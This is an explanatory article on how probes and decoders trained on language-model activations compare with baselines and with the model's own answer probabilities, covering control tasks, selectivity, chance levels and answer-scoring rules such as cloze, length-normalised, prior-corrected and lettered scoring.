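# Comparing probes and decoders with the model's own predictions when testing what a language model represents

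## What a probe or decoder measures, and why the model's own answer is the reference point

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out what information they carry. With large language models, the label is often whether a statement is true, or whether the answer the model is about to give will be correct. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, puts the accuracies reported for such correctness probes at 80 to 90 percent, and adds that high accuracy is not by itself evidence that the activations "know" anything. It has to be compared with a baseline. Random guessing and the wording of the question can both serve as baselines, but the most important comparison is with the model's own answer, which anyone with access to its output probabilities can read without examining its activations.

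The host model, or host, is the language model whose activations are being studied. A decoder is any method that turns those activations into a prediction. The simplest decoders are probes, which are usually linear. The most elaborate are language models that reply in words.

### From a statement to a probability

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduces a set of 6,084 true and false sentences for probing, including the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". A researcher could put this statement into a prompt that ends by asking for "True" or "False". The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes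 each layer as adding to a running total. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward step transforms the information gathered at each position. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation, or hidden state. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model that Kazei probed, has 28 layers, and each activation is a list of 2,048 numbers.

To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final layer's activation at the last position by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, giving probabilities that sum to one. Godey and Artzi (2026) point out in *Lost in Backpropagation* that current architectures share this output stage, although their inner layers differ a good deal.

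Researchers mostly work with the log-probability, the logarithm of the probability the host assigns to a token or a sequence of tokens. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so their log-probabilities add up. Log-probabilities are negative, and values closer to zero mean the text is more likely. OPT-6.7b, one of the two models Azaria and Mitchell probed, gives "The Earth is flat" a log-probability of about −14.5 and "The world is round and rotates" about −24.2, so it assigns the false sentence a far higher probability. Because the raw probability of a sentence doesn't show whether the model treats it as true, researchers need to take some care in constructing a host score, a number computed only from the output probabilities that serves as the host's prediction on the task.

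### Training a probe and testing it

To train a probe for truth, a researcher runs a few hundred or a few thousand labelled statements through the host, records the activation at one layer (often at the last token), and fits a classifier from activation to label. The host's own weights stay frozen. The usual choice is logistic regression:

probability of "true" = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is the function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far each statement's activation lies along that direction. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses this linear form because a more flexible classifier can reach high accuracy through complicated boundaries that don't correspond to any direction in the model.

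The test has to use statements that were not in the probe's training data. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) trains on 80% of its statements and tests on the other 20%, and finds that accuracy peaks in the middle layers. Without such a split, accuracy means very little, because a probe can easily memorise its training statements when each activation has thousands of entries. Azaria and Mitchell's probe, a small neural network rather than a linear classifier, labelled 86.4% of its training statements correctly when it read layer 20 of OPT-6.7b, but averaged 71% on topics absent from its training data. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the training labels at random, leaving no real pattern to learn, the probe still fitted 62.5% of them.

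Accuracy also depends on a threshold, the score above which a statement counts as true. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is a perfect ordering. The two measures can differ widely. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself, Azaria and Mitchell's last-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of 61.9%. The probe ranked the sentences tolerably well, but the threshold of 0.5 was too low. When Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of the sentences to pick a better threshold, it came out near 0.87, and accuracy on the rest was 70.5%.

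### The model's answer is readable by construction

Go back to the prompt about hydrogen. Call the final activation h and the output matrix W. (Most models normalise the activation just before the matrix, and h here is the activation after that step.) The model's entire prediction for the next token is

p = softmax(W h)

W is the same for every prompt, so any difference between the output for this statement and the output for another comes through h.

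Now look only at the two tokens the question asks for. Each has its own row in W, and its logit is that row multiplied by h. Softmax divides both by the same total, which cancels out of the ratio:

log p(True) − log p(False) = (w_True − w_False) · h

The host gives "True" a higher probability than "False" when (w_True − w_False) · h is above zero. This test is a linear probe with direction w_True − w_False and threshold zero, and it needs no separate training. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) rescales the probabilities of a pair of answer letters to sum to one. If we do the same for "True" and "False", the probability of "True" becomes σ((w_True − w_False) · h), which is exactly the logistic-regression formula with the host's own weights. Ferrando and colleagues describe the output matrix more generally as the weights of a probe whose classes are the vocabulary entries.

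Suppose the host gets 80% of the statements right. Then a linear rule that reads h with 80% accuracy exists before the researcher collects any labels. The best possible linear probe on h must be at least as accurate, since this rule is one of the candidates, although a probe fitted to few labels may well be less accurate. If the trained probe also scores 80%, the researcher has learned that something about truth can be read from the activation, but could have learned this by asking the model. Equal accuracies also don't show whether the probe and the host are right about the same statements, since two predictors that are each 80% accurate can disagree on as many as 40% of cases.

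In one of Kazei's experiments, the probe detects the model's coming output. When asked about events after its training data ends, Qwen3-1.7B sometimes refuses and sometimes makes up an answer. A linear probe on the last layer, read before the model produces a word, distinguishes refusals from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.944. Kazei passed the probe's direction through the model's output stage to see which tokens it makes most likely, and the top ten were all versions of "as". Nearly all of the refusals open with "As of my knowledge cutoff", so the probe was detecting the first word of the refusal. Kazei argues that the model must encode a decision it makes itself, because the late activation is the computation that produces the decision. But the model need not represent whether its answer is correct, because that depends on how the answer relates to the world.

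The argument holds strictly only for the final activation at the position where the model is about to answer. Ten layers earlier, the activations still determine the answer, but only when taken together across all positions, and the steps in between are not linear. A linear probe that reads one position in a middle layer may therefore not find the answer. A probe that reads a statement with no question after it is even further removed from the model's answer, because the next token may be a full stop, and the model's verdict on the statement has to come from a separate prompt.

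Qwen3-1.7B turns the 2,048 numbers in h into roughly 152,000 logits. Unless the matrix that does this is degenerate, one can recover h from the full list of log-probabilities. So at the final layer, the full output contains all the information in h. A probe there can beat only a particular host score, which uses the probabilities of just two or four tokens.

### Present, expressed, used

A probe's accuracy tends not to distinguish between information being present in the activations, the model expressing it, and the model using it.

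Saying that a model's activations contain an answer is a very weak claim. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) builds on a proof that, under conditions GPT-2 meets, no two different texts produce the same set of activations, a property named in the title of *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). The activations for "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34" therefore determine the sentence, and anyone with the sentence and a periodic table can work out that it is false. In this sense, even a model that has never seen any chemistry "contains" the answer. People who claim that a model represents truth mean something narrower, usually that a simple probe can extract it. That claim depends on how simple the probe is and how much its training labels contributed to the result.

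A model can represent a fact without expressing it in its output. Oliver's Notes' *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, a web page on interpretability, treats "the model knows X" as shorthand for saying that a stated readout can decode X from the activations while the output distribution does not show it in the corresponding way. *What do your logits know?* (2026) discusses the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to activations from earlier layers, and cites work in which the lens revealed facts that the model had been explicitly told to withhold. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced a gap by putting wrongly answered questions before the prompts for a model called UnifiedQA. Their probe learns without labels by requiring the probabilities of a statement and its negation to add up to one. The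 accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

A probe can pick up information that plays no part in the model's prediction, so neither kind of accuracy shows whether the model uses that information. Testing this requires intervening on the activations.

### From parts of speech to truth

Earlier probing studies compared probe scores with other reference points. Belinkov (2022), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, distinguishes the original model, which maps inputs to outputs on the task it learned, from the probing classifier, which maps that model's activations to some other property. A probe score of 87.8, for example, is hard to interpret alone, so Belinkov recommends comparing it with a baseline and an upper bound, or "skyline". Researchers had used baselines such as always predicting the most common label, training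 probes on simpler representations such as static word vectors, and training probes on a randomised copy of the model, from which a classifier can still extract a significant amount of information. For skylines, they had used human performance, the best published result, or a dedicated model trained to predict the property without being restricted to the original model's activations. Belinkov also describes a control by Hewitt and Liang, who trained the same probe on randomised labels and subtracted that score from the original to see how much of the result was memorisation.

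These baselines do not include the host's own answer to the probing question, and in much of that work the host could not have given one. One of Belinkov's examples is a sentiment model whose activations are probed for parts of speech. The model outputs only a sentiment, so it cannot label a word as a noun. But when the probe is for truth or correctness, a researcher can ask a language model the question directly, and the probe and the host then attempt the same task.

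Burns and colleagues wanted to find what models know as distinct from what they say, so their main comparison was between probes and the models' own answers. Averaged over ten datasets and five of their six models, the models' own answers were 62.8% accurate, the unsupervised probe reached 71.2%, and a supervised logistic-regression probe, which they treated as a ceiling, reached 83.7%. *Inside-Out* (2025) used this kind of comparison to define hidden knowledge, which a model has when some internal function ranks answers more accurately than any external one.

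More recent measurements suggest that much of a probe's apparent success can come from information already available in the model's output. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained linear probes to predict how badly a model would do on each next token. Controlling for the model's confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the raw signal across 14 models. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, gave an error detector the prompt, the answer text, the token scores and the agreement between repeated samples, then added activations. This raised AUROC by about 0.004 on an open-ended recall task and 0.039 on multiple choice. Activations alone had been the better detector on the recall task, where they added less.

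A probe can also add information beyond the model's own output. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compares a probe with the model's own confidence on the half of items where the model is most confident. On Geometry of Truth, a collection of true and false statements, a logistic probe passed this test for all fifteen models. On some other datasets, where confident answers were right 74% to 83% of the time, the output was already a good predictor, so a probe could add little.

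### The ladder of comparisons

The baselines range from chance to the strongest fair version of the host. Chance is the score of random guessing, which is 50% on a balanced set of true and false statements. The majority-class baseline always gives the most common label and can score far higher. For example, of the 549 questions that Qwen3-1.7B either refused or got wrong in Kazei's benchmark, it got 402 wrong, so answering "wrong" every time is 73.2% accurate. A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on the same labels that sees the input's words but not the host's activations. It can predict labels from clues in the wording, such as a recent year in a question that the host will probably refuse.

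The host score comes next, and above it is the recalibrated host score, which is the host score after fitting a threshold or simple rescaling on the labels the probe received. Even a crude correction can matter. Burns and colleagues shifted the host's threshold, without using labels, so that its answers split evenly between the two options. This raised its average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2% and cut the unsupervised probe's lead from 8.4 points to 4.

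Azaria and Mitchell compared their probe with several of these baselines. Chance was 50%, and a classifier on text representations from BERT, a separate language model, reached 54%. OPT-6.7b itself reached 54% when it saw a few solved examples first, and 56% when they compared its probabilities for the statement after "It is true that" and after "It is false that". The probe reached 71%, higher than all of these, but the model's own scores were close to chance. When they asked it outright whether a statement was true, without solved examples, it never exceeded 52%.

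A decoder can score above, level with or below its host model, and the result may depend on how the host's answers are scored. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe on 12 models and three knowledge benchmarks. The probe was the average difference between activations for correct and incorrect answers, estimated from 50 labelled questions. It beat the host in 34 of the 36 combinations when the host was scored by the probability of each answer's own words. It lost in all 36, by 3.4 to 26.0 points, when compared with the host's best score from prompts that listed the options by letter. On a fourth benchmark, TruthfulQA, which collects questions that invite common misconceptions, the same kind of probe beat the host in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points, but had no advantage for Qwen2.5-14B.

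## Chance, majority-class and text-only baselines

The score a decoder can reach without useful information from the host model depends on both the metric and the data. Suppose a researcher has 100 questions, each with four candidate answers of which one is correct, and labels the 400 question-answer pairs "correct" or "incorrect". A decoder that always says "incorrect" has an accuracy of 75%, while one that guesses by coin toss averages 50%.

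Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on correct pairs and the accuracy on incorrect pairs, so favouring the more common label doesn't raise the score. A classifier that always answers "incorrect" gets 0% on the correct pairs and 100% on the incorrect ones, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. Its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every pair the same score and ties count as half. If the task is instead to choose one answer per question, a random choice is right 25% of the time.

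A decoder with 76% accuracy on these pairs is therefore only one percentage point better than a constant answer, but it may still be useful. Suppose a decoder always scores the correct answer highest of the four but keeps every score below 0.5. Its accuracy on pairs would be 75%, the same as the majority-class baseline, even though its highest-scoring answer would be right for every question.

Other metrics have their own chance levels. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), which probes for the kind of reasoning step a model is writing, reports the area under the precision-recall curve, whose chance level is the share of positive cases. This is 0.143 near the start of the reasoning, where there are seven labels, and 0.200 later, where there are five. The chance level for AUROC is 0.5 throughout. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) gives a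 general baseline, which labels a random subset of the cases positive, with the subset's size chosen to maximize the expected score on the metric in use. The paper proves that no rule that ignores the input can do better, provided the metric doesn't depend on the order of the cases. For accuracy on the 400 pairs, the best subset is empty, which gives the majority-class baseline again. For the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, the best choice is to call every pair correct, which scores 0.4.

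A model's predictions can be less accurate than the majority-class baseline and still carry a good deal of information. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (*Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B the hospital discharge summaries of cancer patients and asked whether each patient would survive the next 90 days. About 16% died. Always predicting survival was 83.6% accurate, averaged over 11 types of cancer, while the model was 75.1% accurate because it predicted death for 36% of patients. Yet its AUROC was 0.858, so it ranked the patients well. Fitting a separate threshold for each cancer raised accuracy to 86.5%, but mostly by reducing the number of predicted deaths, and balanced accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.65.

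Chance also rises when a researcher tries many probes and reports the best one. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) calculates the expected best score of t random classifiers on n examples. If F(k) is the probability that one random classifier gets at most k examples right, then all t of them get at most k right with probability F(k)^t, and

expected best accuracy = (1/n) · Σ [1 − F(k − 1)^t], summed over k from 1 to n

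Picking the best of 28 layers, as in a model like Qwen3-1.7B, would raise chance accuracy on 100 balanced examples from 50% to about 60% if the probes were independent. Probes on neighbouring layers are far from independent, so the real increase is smaller, and choosing the layer on separate data removes it. Kazei takes the best of 29 layer readings but the best of only four text-based baselines, and notes that this slightly favours the probe. In a test with permuted labels, margins of around one point turned out not to be evidence of a real difference.

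### What the text gives away

If a decoder beats chance and the majority-class baseline, its predictions vary with the input in a way that is related to the label. That relation may come entirely from the wording of the input. A text-only baseline checks for this, provided it uses the same training and test examples as the probe.

The usual text-only baseline is a bag of words, which counts how often each word occurs and ignores the order. TF-IDF, a common variant, gives less weight to words that occur in most texts. N-grams add short runs of words or characters, so that "not true" counts separately from "not" and "true". A sentence embedding is a vector from a separate language model, and can capture similarities of meaning that word counts miss. This makes it harder to beat, but a probe that fails to outperform it doesn't show that the label is superficial, since the embedding model has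 also learned a lot about language. lmprobe's *Baseline*, the documentation of a probing library, lists all of these along with cruder features such as sentence length. Researchers can also test a baseline that uses candidate answers without their questions, which matters on TruthfulQA, or a verbalizer that receives no activations.

How well text-only baselines perform varies a lot between tasks. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF alone reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 at detecting toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), because slurs and stock phrases identify them. For sentiment, activations beat TF-IDF by 13 points. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one of its probes of moral content to beat TF-IDF by at least 10 points. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, probes beat the best text classifier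 overall in all three models, but lost narrowly on steps that break a problem into parts, because models write those steps in stereotyped language.

The performance of a text-only baseline also depends on the number of training labels. On toxicity, TF-IDF had an AUROC of 0.904 with about 5,000 labels but 0.836 with 500, so a study that gives its text classifier fewer labels than its probe will exaggerate what the activations add.

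The wording of a question can help predict whether the host will answer it correctly, even though that label depends on what the host has learned, because some kinds of questions are harder than others. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) points out that a question's subject area alone gives a rough guess at whether a model knows the answer. A detector that relies on such shortcuts could wrongly indicate that the model doesn't know about Lincoln.

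Kazei measured how much of a correctness probe's success such cues can account for. The benchmark has 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, in three categories: well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the training data ends. Qwen3-1.7B answered 30.0% correctly, so the majority-class baseline is 70.0%. The probe reached 82.4%, a gain of 12.4 points. A TF-IDF baseline reached 76.7%, which cuts the gain to 5.7 points. A classifier that used eight simple measurements, such as the question's length and whether it names a year, reached 77.3%, and adding the subject area brought this to 77.9%. Adding the category as well raised the baseline to 80.0% and cut the probe's gain to 2.4 points.

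Including the category makes the baseline rather harsh, because a person assigned it by expected difficulty. The model got 62.2% of the well-known questions right, 33.3% of the obscure ones and 19.5% of those about later events, and Kazei calls the category a "difficulty oracle". But most of the shrinkage came before the category was added, when the text and subject area removed nearly eight of the 12.4 points. On questions about events before the cutoff, the probe's gain fell from 32.1 points over the majority class to 3.0 over the strongest baseline. On obscure questions, where the category is the same for every item, the simple measurements beat the probe by 2.5 points. The probes' accuracy on these three sets varied by 3 to 6 points between test folds, so none of the margins is clearly different from zero on this evidence. When Kazei drew repeated balanced samples, the small gain on all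 questions held up, while the gains within categories remained consistent with zero.

This result doesn't hold for every model. On balanced samples from PopQA and TriviaQA, two collections of factual questions, a correctness probe on Llama 3.2 3B beat the strongest text-based baseline by 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the larger Qwen3-4B gained only 5.8 points on PopQA. Llama's frequent refusals don't explain it either, because gains of 20.8 and 17.7 points remained after Kazei removed them. Kazei suspects the cause is a training stage that taught Llama to refuse questions it would get wrong, but the experiment can't separate this from other differences between the model families. None of the four baselines includes the probed model's output probabilities, so these large gains are over the question's text, not over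 Llama's own predictions.

### Controls on the probe and the model

A probe's good score may reflect what the probe learned in training as much as anything in the activations. One check is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels. It may still fit many of its training labels, as Azaria and Mitchell's did, but it should score no better than chance on new examples. If it scores higher, there is probably an error, such as the same items appearing in both the training and test data.

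Shuffling destroys every regularity, so it can't reveal a probe that succeeds by memorising words that occur in both sets. For this purpose, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the words and made the labels arbitrary. Their main task was to label words with parts of speech, using 45 tags. In the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and assigned it to every occurrence of that word, whatever the sentence. A probe can learn this only by identifying the word from its activation and remembering its tag. They then defined

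selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with one small hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the control task shows that the neural network could have reached its high score mostly by memorising words. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its part-of-speech accuracy by a tenth of a point.

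A whole statement rarely occurs twice, so a control task for truth or correctness needs some other feature that repeats. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when researchers patch them in, and earlier positions succeed more often. One control gives all activations at the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so position alone can't explain why a probe does better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Selectivity against the shuffled control, measured as a difference in AUROC, averaged 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B, and was positive for all 50 probes.

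*Probing via Prompting* (2022) built a probe from prompts that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption behind selectivity that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. If a model's activations make words very easy to tell apart, they also contribute to the control score.

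Another control is to probe a copy of the model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that comparing a probe with random guessing confuses structure that the model computes with structure already present in the input. The paper keeps a model's word embeddings, randomises the layers above them, and repeats this 100 times. A linear readout of spatial information from the last layer of the randomised models still explained about 38% of the variance (R² ≈ 0.38). The readout from the trained model did significantly better, and one can attribute only that difference to training.

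A probe can be almost as accurate on an untrained network as on a trained one. Linear probes labelled parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy from ELMo's second layer and 96.3% from an untrained network given ELMo's word vectors. Selectivity differed more, at 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang take this as a sign that probes on the trained layer depend less on recognising individual words.

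Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, doubted that any of these controls could establish that models represent grammatical structure, as researchers at the time wanted to conclude. They proposed instead that a word's activation contains a compressed copy of its neighbours, from which the probe infers the grammar. They trained classifiers to identify the neighbouring words from a single BERT activation. At the best layer, the classifiers identified the next word 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2%, compared with 11 to 12% for ELMo's word embeddings, which contain no context.

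Random labels can't rule this explanation out, because they test only memorisation. Plain word embeddings can't either, since they lack the neighbours. An untrained network does mix in the neighbours, but a trained one might store them in a more convenient form. Kunz and Kuhlmann also tested the idea that a weaker probe is safer. If BERT represents grammar directly, its advantage over plain embeddings should be largest when the probe has little training data. Instead, when the probe predicted the type of grammatical relation between two words, plain embeddings did better with up to 1,024 training examples, and BERT's middle layer did better only with more.

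Giving the classifier the whole text partly addresses this objection, because the classifier then has the neighbouring words as well. But everything in the activations comes from the text and the host's weights, and a powerful enough classifier could learn to compute the same things from the text alone. Beating a bag-of-words classifier therefore shows that the host has made the label easier to extract, but not in what form the host represents it.

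### How the gain changes with the baseline

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, report all the main comparisons on one task. They probed four models for what a user's request would require of an AI agent: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs any calculation or reasoning, and whether it changes something in the world, such as making a booking. Three yes-or-no questions give eight classes, and a prediction counts as correct only if all three parts are right. They trained the probes on 1,600 requests and tested them on 920, with equal numbers in every class. The model itself had to classify the same requests in words, after reading the definitions and four solved examples. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, whose probe was 94.0% accurate:

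| Baseline | Accuracy | Probe's gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing among eight classes | 12.5% | 81.5 |
| The model's own four-shot answer | 68.0% | 26.0 |
| Bag of words | 83.3% | 10.8 |
| Sentence embedding | 84.1% | 9.9 |
| N-grams | 86.0% | 8.0 |

The title refers to the 26-point gap between the probe and the model's answer, which Choo and colleagues interpret as information that the model has but doesn't reliably express. The n-gram classifier also beats the model's answer, by 18 points, but it never sees an activation, so its lead isn't evidence of what Llama knows. The classifier learned how this particular scheme sorts requests from 1,600 labelled examples, and four examples evidently don't teach Llama the same thing. Some of the scheme's rules are conventions. For example, "find a hotel" counts as only looking something up, even if the user means to book. So at most the remaining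 8 points are evidence of something in the activations that text classifiers of this kind can't find.

Ranking the four models by how far the probe beats the model's own answers would mostly rank them by how badly they handled the prompt. Mistral 7B had the widest gap between probe and answers, 38.2 points, because its own answers were the least accurate, at 54.4%. But its probe beat the n-grams by only 6.5 points, a smaller margin than for Llama or Gemma 2 9B. Gemma had the narrowest gap between probe and answers, 25.3 points, and the largest gain over the n-grams, 8.8 points. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that a trained probe and a fixed prompt have different access to the model, and that other prompts might do better.

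Choo and colleagues also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a live inventory, but the request itself includes the number the user asks for. On these requests, the Llama probe fell to 60.5%, the bag of words to 38.6% and the n-grams to 35.9%. The probe's lead over the bag of words doubled to 21.8 points, so these requests give better evidence than the main test that the activations contain more than surface cues. The probe's drop of more than 33 points suggests that it had also been relying on such cues. They give no score for the models' own answers on these requests, so we don't know whether the wording would have led Llama to answer wrongly.

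A decoder can also pass every test in this section without improving on the host's own answers. For example, it could copy the host's answer using the direction w_True − w_False from the output matrix. If the host classifies about 80% of a balanced set of statements correctly and the best text classifier about 60%, this decoder beats chance by about 30 points and the text classifier by about 20, but is no more accurate than the host. It has no training labels to memorise, and the same procedure would fall to chance in a randomised copy of the model.

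In the clinical experiment, Zhan and colleagues trained a linear probe on Qwen3-8B's final layer and reached an AUROC of 0.868. This is far above chance (0.5) and 0.025 above TF-IDF. However, the probe was trained on 8,126 records from all the cancers together, while each text classifier had at most 1,733 records from a single cancer. The probe scored 0.011 higher than the model's own answer and 0.006 higher than a sentence embedding, and the latter difference is within the margin of error.

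Kazei's refusal probe on Qwen3-1.7B did much better against text-based baselines, but its direction favours the word "as", with which most of the refusals begin. The probe distinguished refusals from wrong answers with 89.4% accuracy, 7.4 points above the best text-based baseline. The margin was 9.6 points when both kinds of response were to questions about events after the cutoff. Both margins are about four times the variation between folds. In a sample of 30 refusals and 30 wrong answers, all of the refusals and three of the wrong answers opened with one of a few words such as "As" or "There", so the first word alone would have sorted 57 of the 60 correctly.

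## How to read the model's own prediction from its probabilities

A language model has no separate output for the probability that an answer is correct, but researchers can construct a score for each answer from the model's token probabilities in several ways. The model's prediction could be the candidate answer whose words are most probable after the question, the answer whose letter is most probable after a list of options, or the answer the model generates most often across repeated samples. The same model can give different answers under these rules.

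### Scoring an answer by its own words

In cloze scoring, the researcher puts the question in the prompt, appends one candidate answer at a time, and reads off the probability of the answer's words. The host never sees the other candidates. If q is the prompt and the answer a consists of the tokens a₁ to aₙ, the simplest score is the summed log-probability:

sum(a) = log P(a₁ | q) + log P(a₂ | q, a₁) + … + log P(aₙ | q, a₁ … aₙ₋₁)

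This is the logarithm of the probability that the host would write exactly these words next. Each extra token can only lower it, so it favours short answers. The length-normalised score corrects for this by dividing by the number of tokens:

mean(a) = sum(a) / n

Some researchers divide by the number of characters instead. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in more than 100 languages, divides by the number of bytes. Neither count depends on how a model splits text into tokens.

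Prior-corrected scoring subtracts the log-probability the answer would have without the question:

corrected(a) = log P(a | q) − log P(a)

Papers usually call this PMI, for pointwise mutual information. It measures how much the question raises the probability of the answer.

In this invented example, the choice of rule changes the host's answer. Answer A is one token long and answer B is four.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Favours |
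|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | −3.91 | −4.82 | A |
| Mean per token | −3.91 | −1.20 | B |
| Log-probability without the question | −7.0 | −5.5 | |
| Prior-corrected score | 3.09 | 0.68 | A |

Converted to probabilities, the sums are about 2% for A and 0.8% for B. The mean favours B because B's tokens have a typical probability of about 30% each. That may be weak evidence about the answer as a whole, since the later tokens of a name or a stock phrase are often nearly certain once the first has appeared. Prior correction strongly favours A, because the question makes A about 22 times more probable and B only about twice as probable.

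If A is correct, a decoder that picks A scores higher than the host under length normalisation and the same as the host under the other two rules, even though the host is the same in all three cases.

### Competing wordings and prior probability

Summed log-probability has a problem besides length. The host divides its probability among all the ways of wording an answer, but the list of options includes only one wording of each. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model will give much of its probability to "Bathtub", which isn't an option. This leaves less for "Whirlpool bath", so a common but wrong word such as "Puddle" may get a higher probability. In another example, GPT-3 correctly gives "USA" a higher probability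 than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but it gives "Canada" the higher probability when "U.S. of A." replaces "USA".

Holtzman and colleagues' remedy is prior correction, since a rare wording is also rare without the question. They found that probability estimates for an answer with no context varied wildly, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not been trained to score isolated fragments. They therefore keep a short stub of the prompt, such as "because" or "? the answer is:", and measure the answer's probability after that. The host score therefore depends on the choice of stub.

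By Bayes' rule, the corrected score also equals log P(q | a) − log P(q). The second term is the same for every candidate, so the score ranks answers by how probable each one makes the question. This leaves out the host's prior, which is the probability it assigns to each answer without the question. Leaving out the prior helps when it reflects only how common a phrase is, but hurts when more probable phrases are more likely to be correct.

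No rule wins everywhere. Holtzman and colleagues report these accuracies for the largest GPT-3 model on three sets of four-option questions. The last column shows what the stub alone achieves, ignoring the question:

| Benchmark | Sum | Mean per token | Prior-corrected | Stub only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% | 36.2% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% | 43.5% |
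| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% | 10.6% |

The last column suggests why prior correction helps in one case and not the others. On OpenBookQA, picking the phrase with the highest prior probability is right only 10.6% of the time, far below the 25% expected by chance, so the prior is misleading and subtracting it raises accuracy by 24.8 points over the sum. On the other two, the prior is right more often than chance, so subtracting it discards useful information. This explanation doesn't fit COPA, a test of cause and effect with two options, where the stub alone scores 56.0%, slightly above chance, and prior correction still improves on the sum by four points.

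*OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, fixes a rule for each benchmark in advance. It uses prior correction for OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, the harder companion to ARC-Easy. It divides by characters on ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQA and the exam-style benchmark MMLU, and uses the plain sum on BoolQ and WinoGrande. Accuracy under these rules is generally close to what the best normalisation for each model would give. Correcting for length can itself distort results, as on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, where dividing by characters slightly improved some models' accuracy just because "yes" is one letter longer than "no".

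### Scoring a letter

Lettered scoring avoids these problems by listing all the options in the prompt as A, B, C and so on, and comparing only the letters:

lettered(a) = log P(letter of a | q, list of options)

Each answer letter is one token, so answer length no longer affects the score, and unlisted wordings no longer take probability from the listed ones. But the model has to match the letters to the answers, which some small models can barely do.

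Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight instruction-tuned models with fewer than two billion parameters. One task, HaluEval, offers a correct answer and a false one, and the released files always list the correct answer first. With lettered scoring, SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% in the released order but 0.5% when the researchers reversed the options, because it almost always chose the first option. The average of the two scores is 49%, about chance. TinyLlama-1.1B mostly chose the second option, scoring 18.8% in the released order and 80.2% in reverse. On average across all the models and datasets, reversing the order left the model's answer unchanged in only 45% of cases.

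A researcher can balance out position preferences by presenting the options in every rotation, so that each answer appears once in each position, and averaging the answer's score:

balanced(a) = average over rotations r of log P(letter of a in r | q, options in order r)

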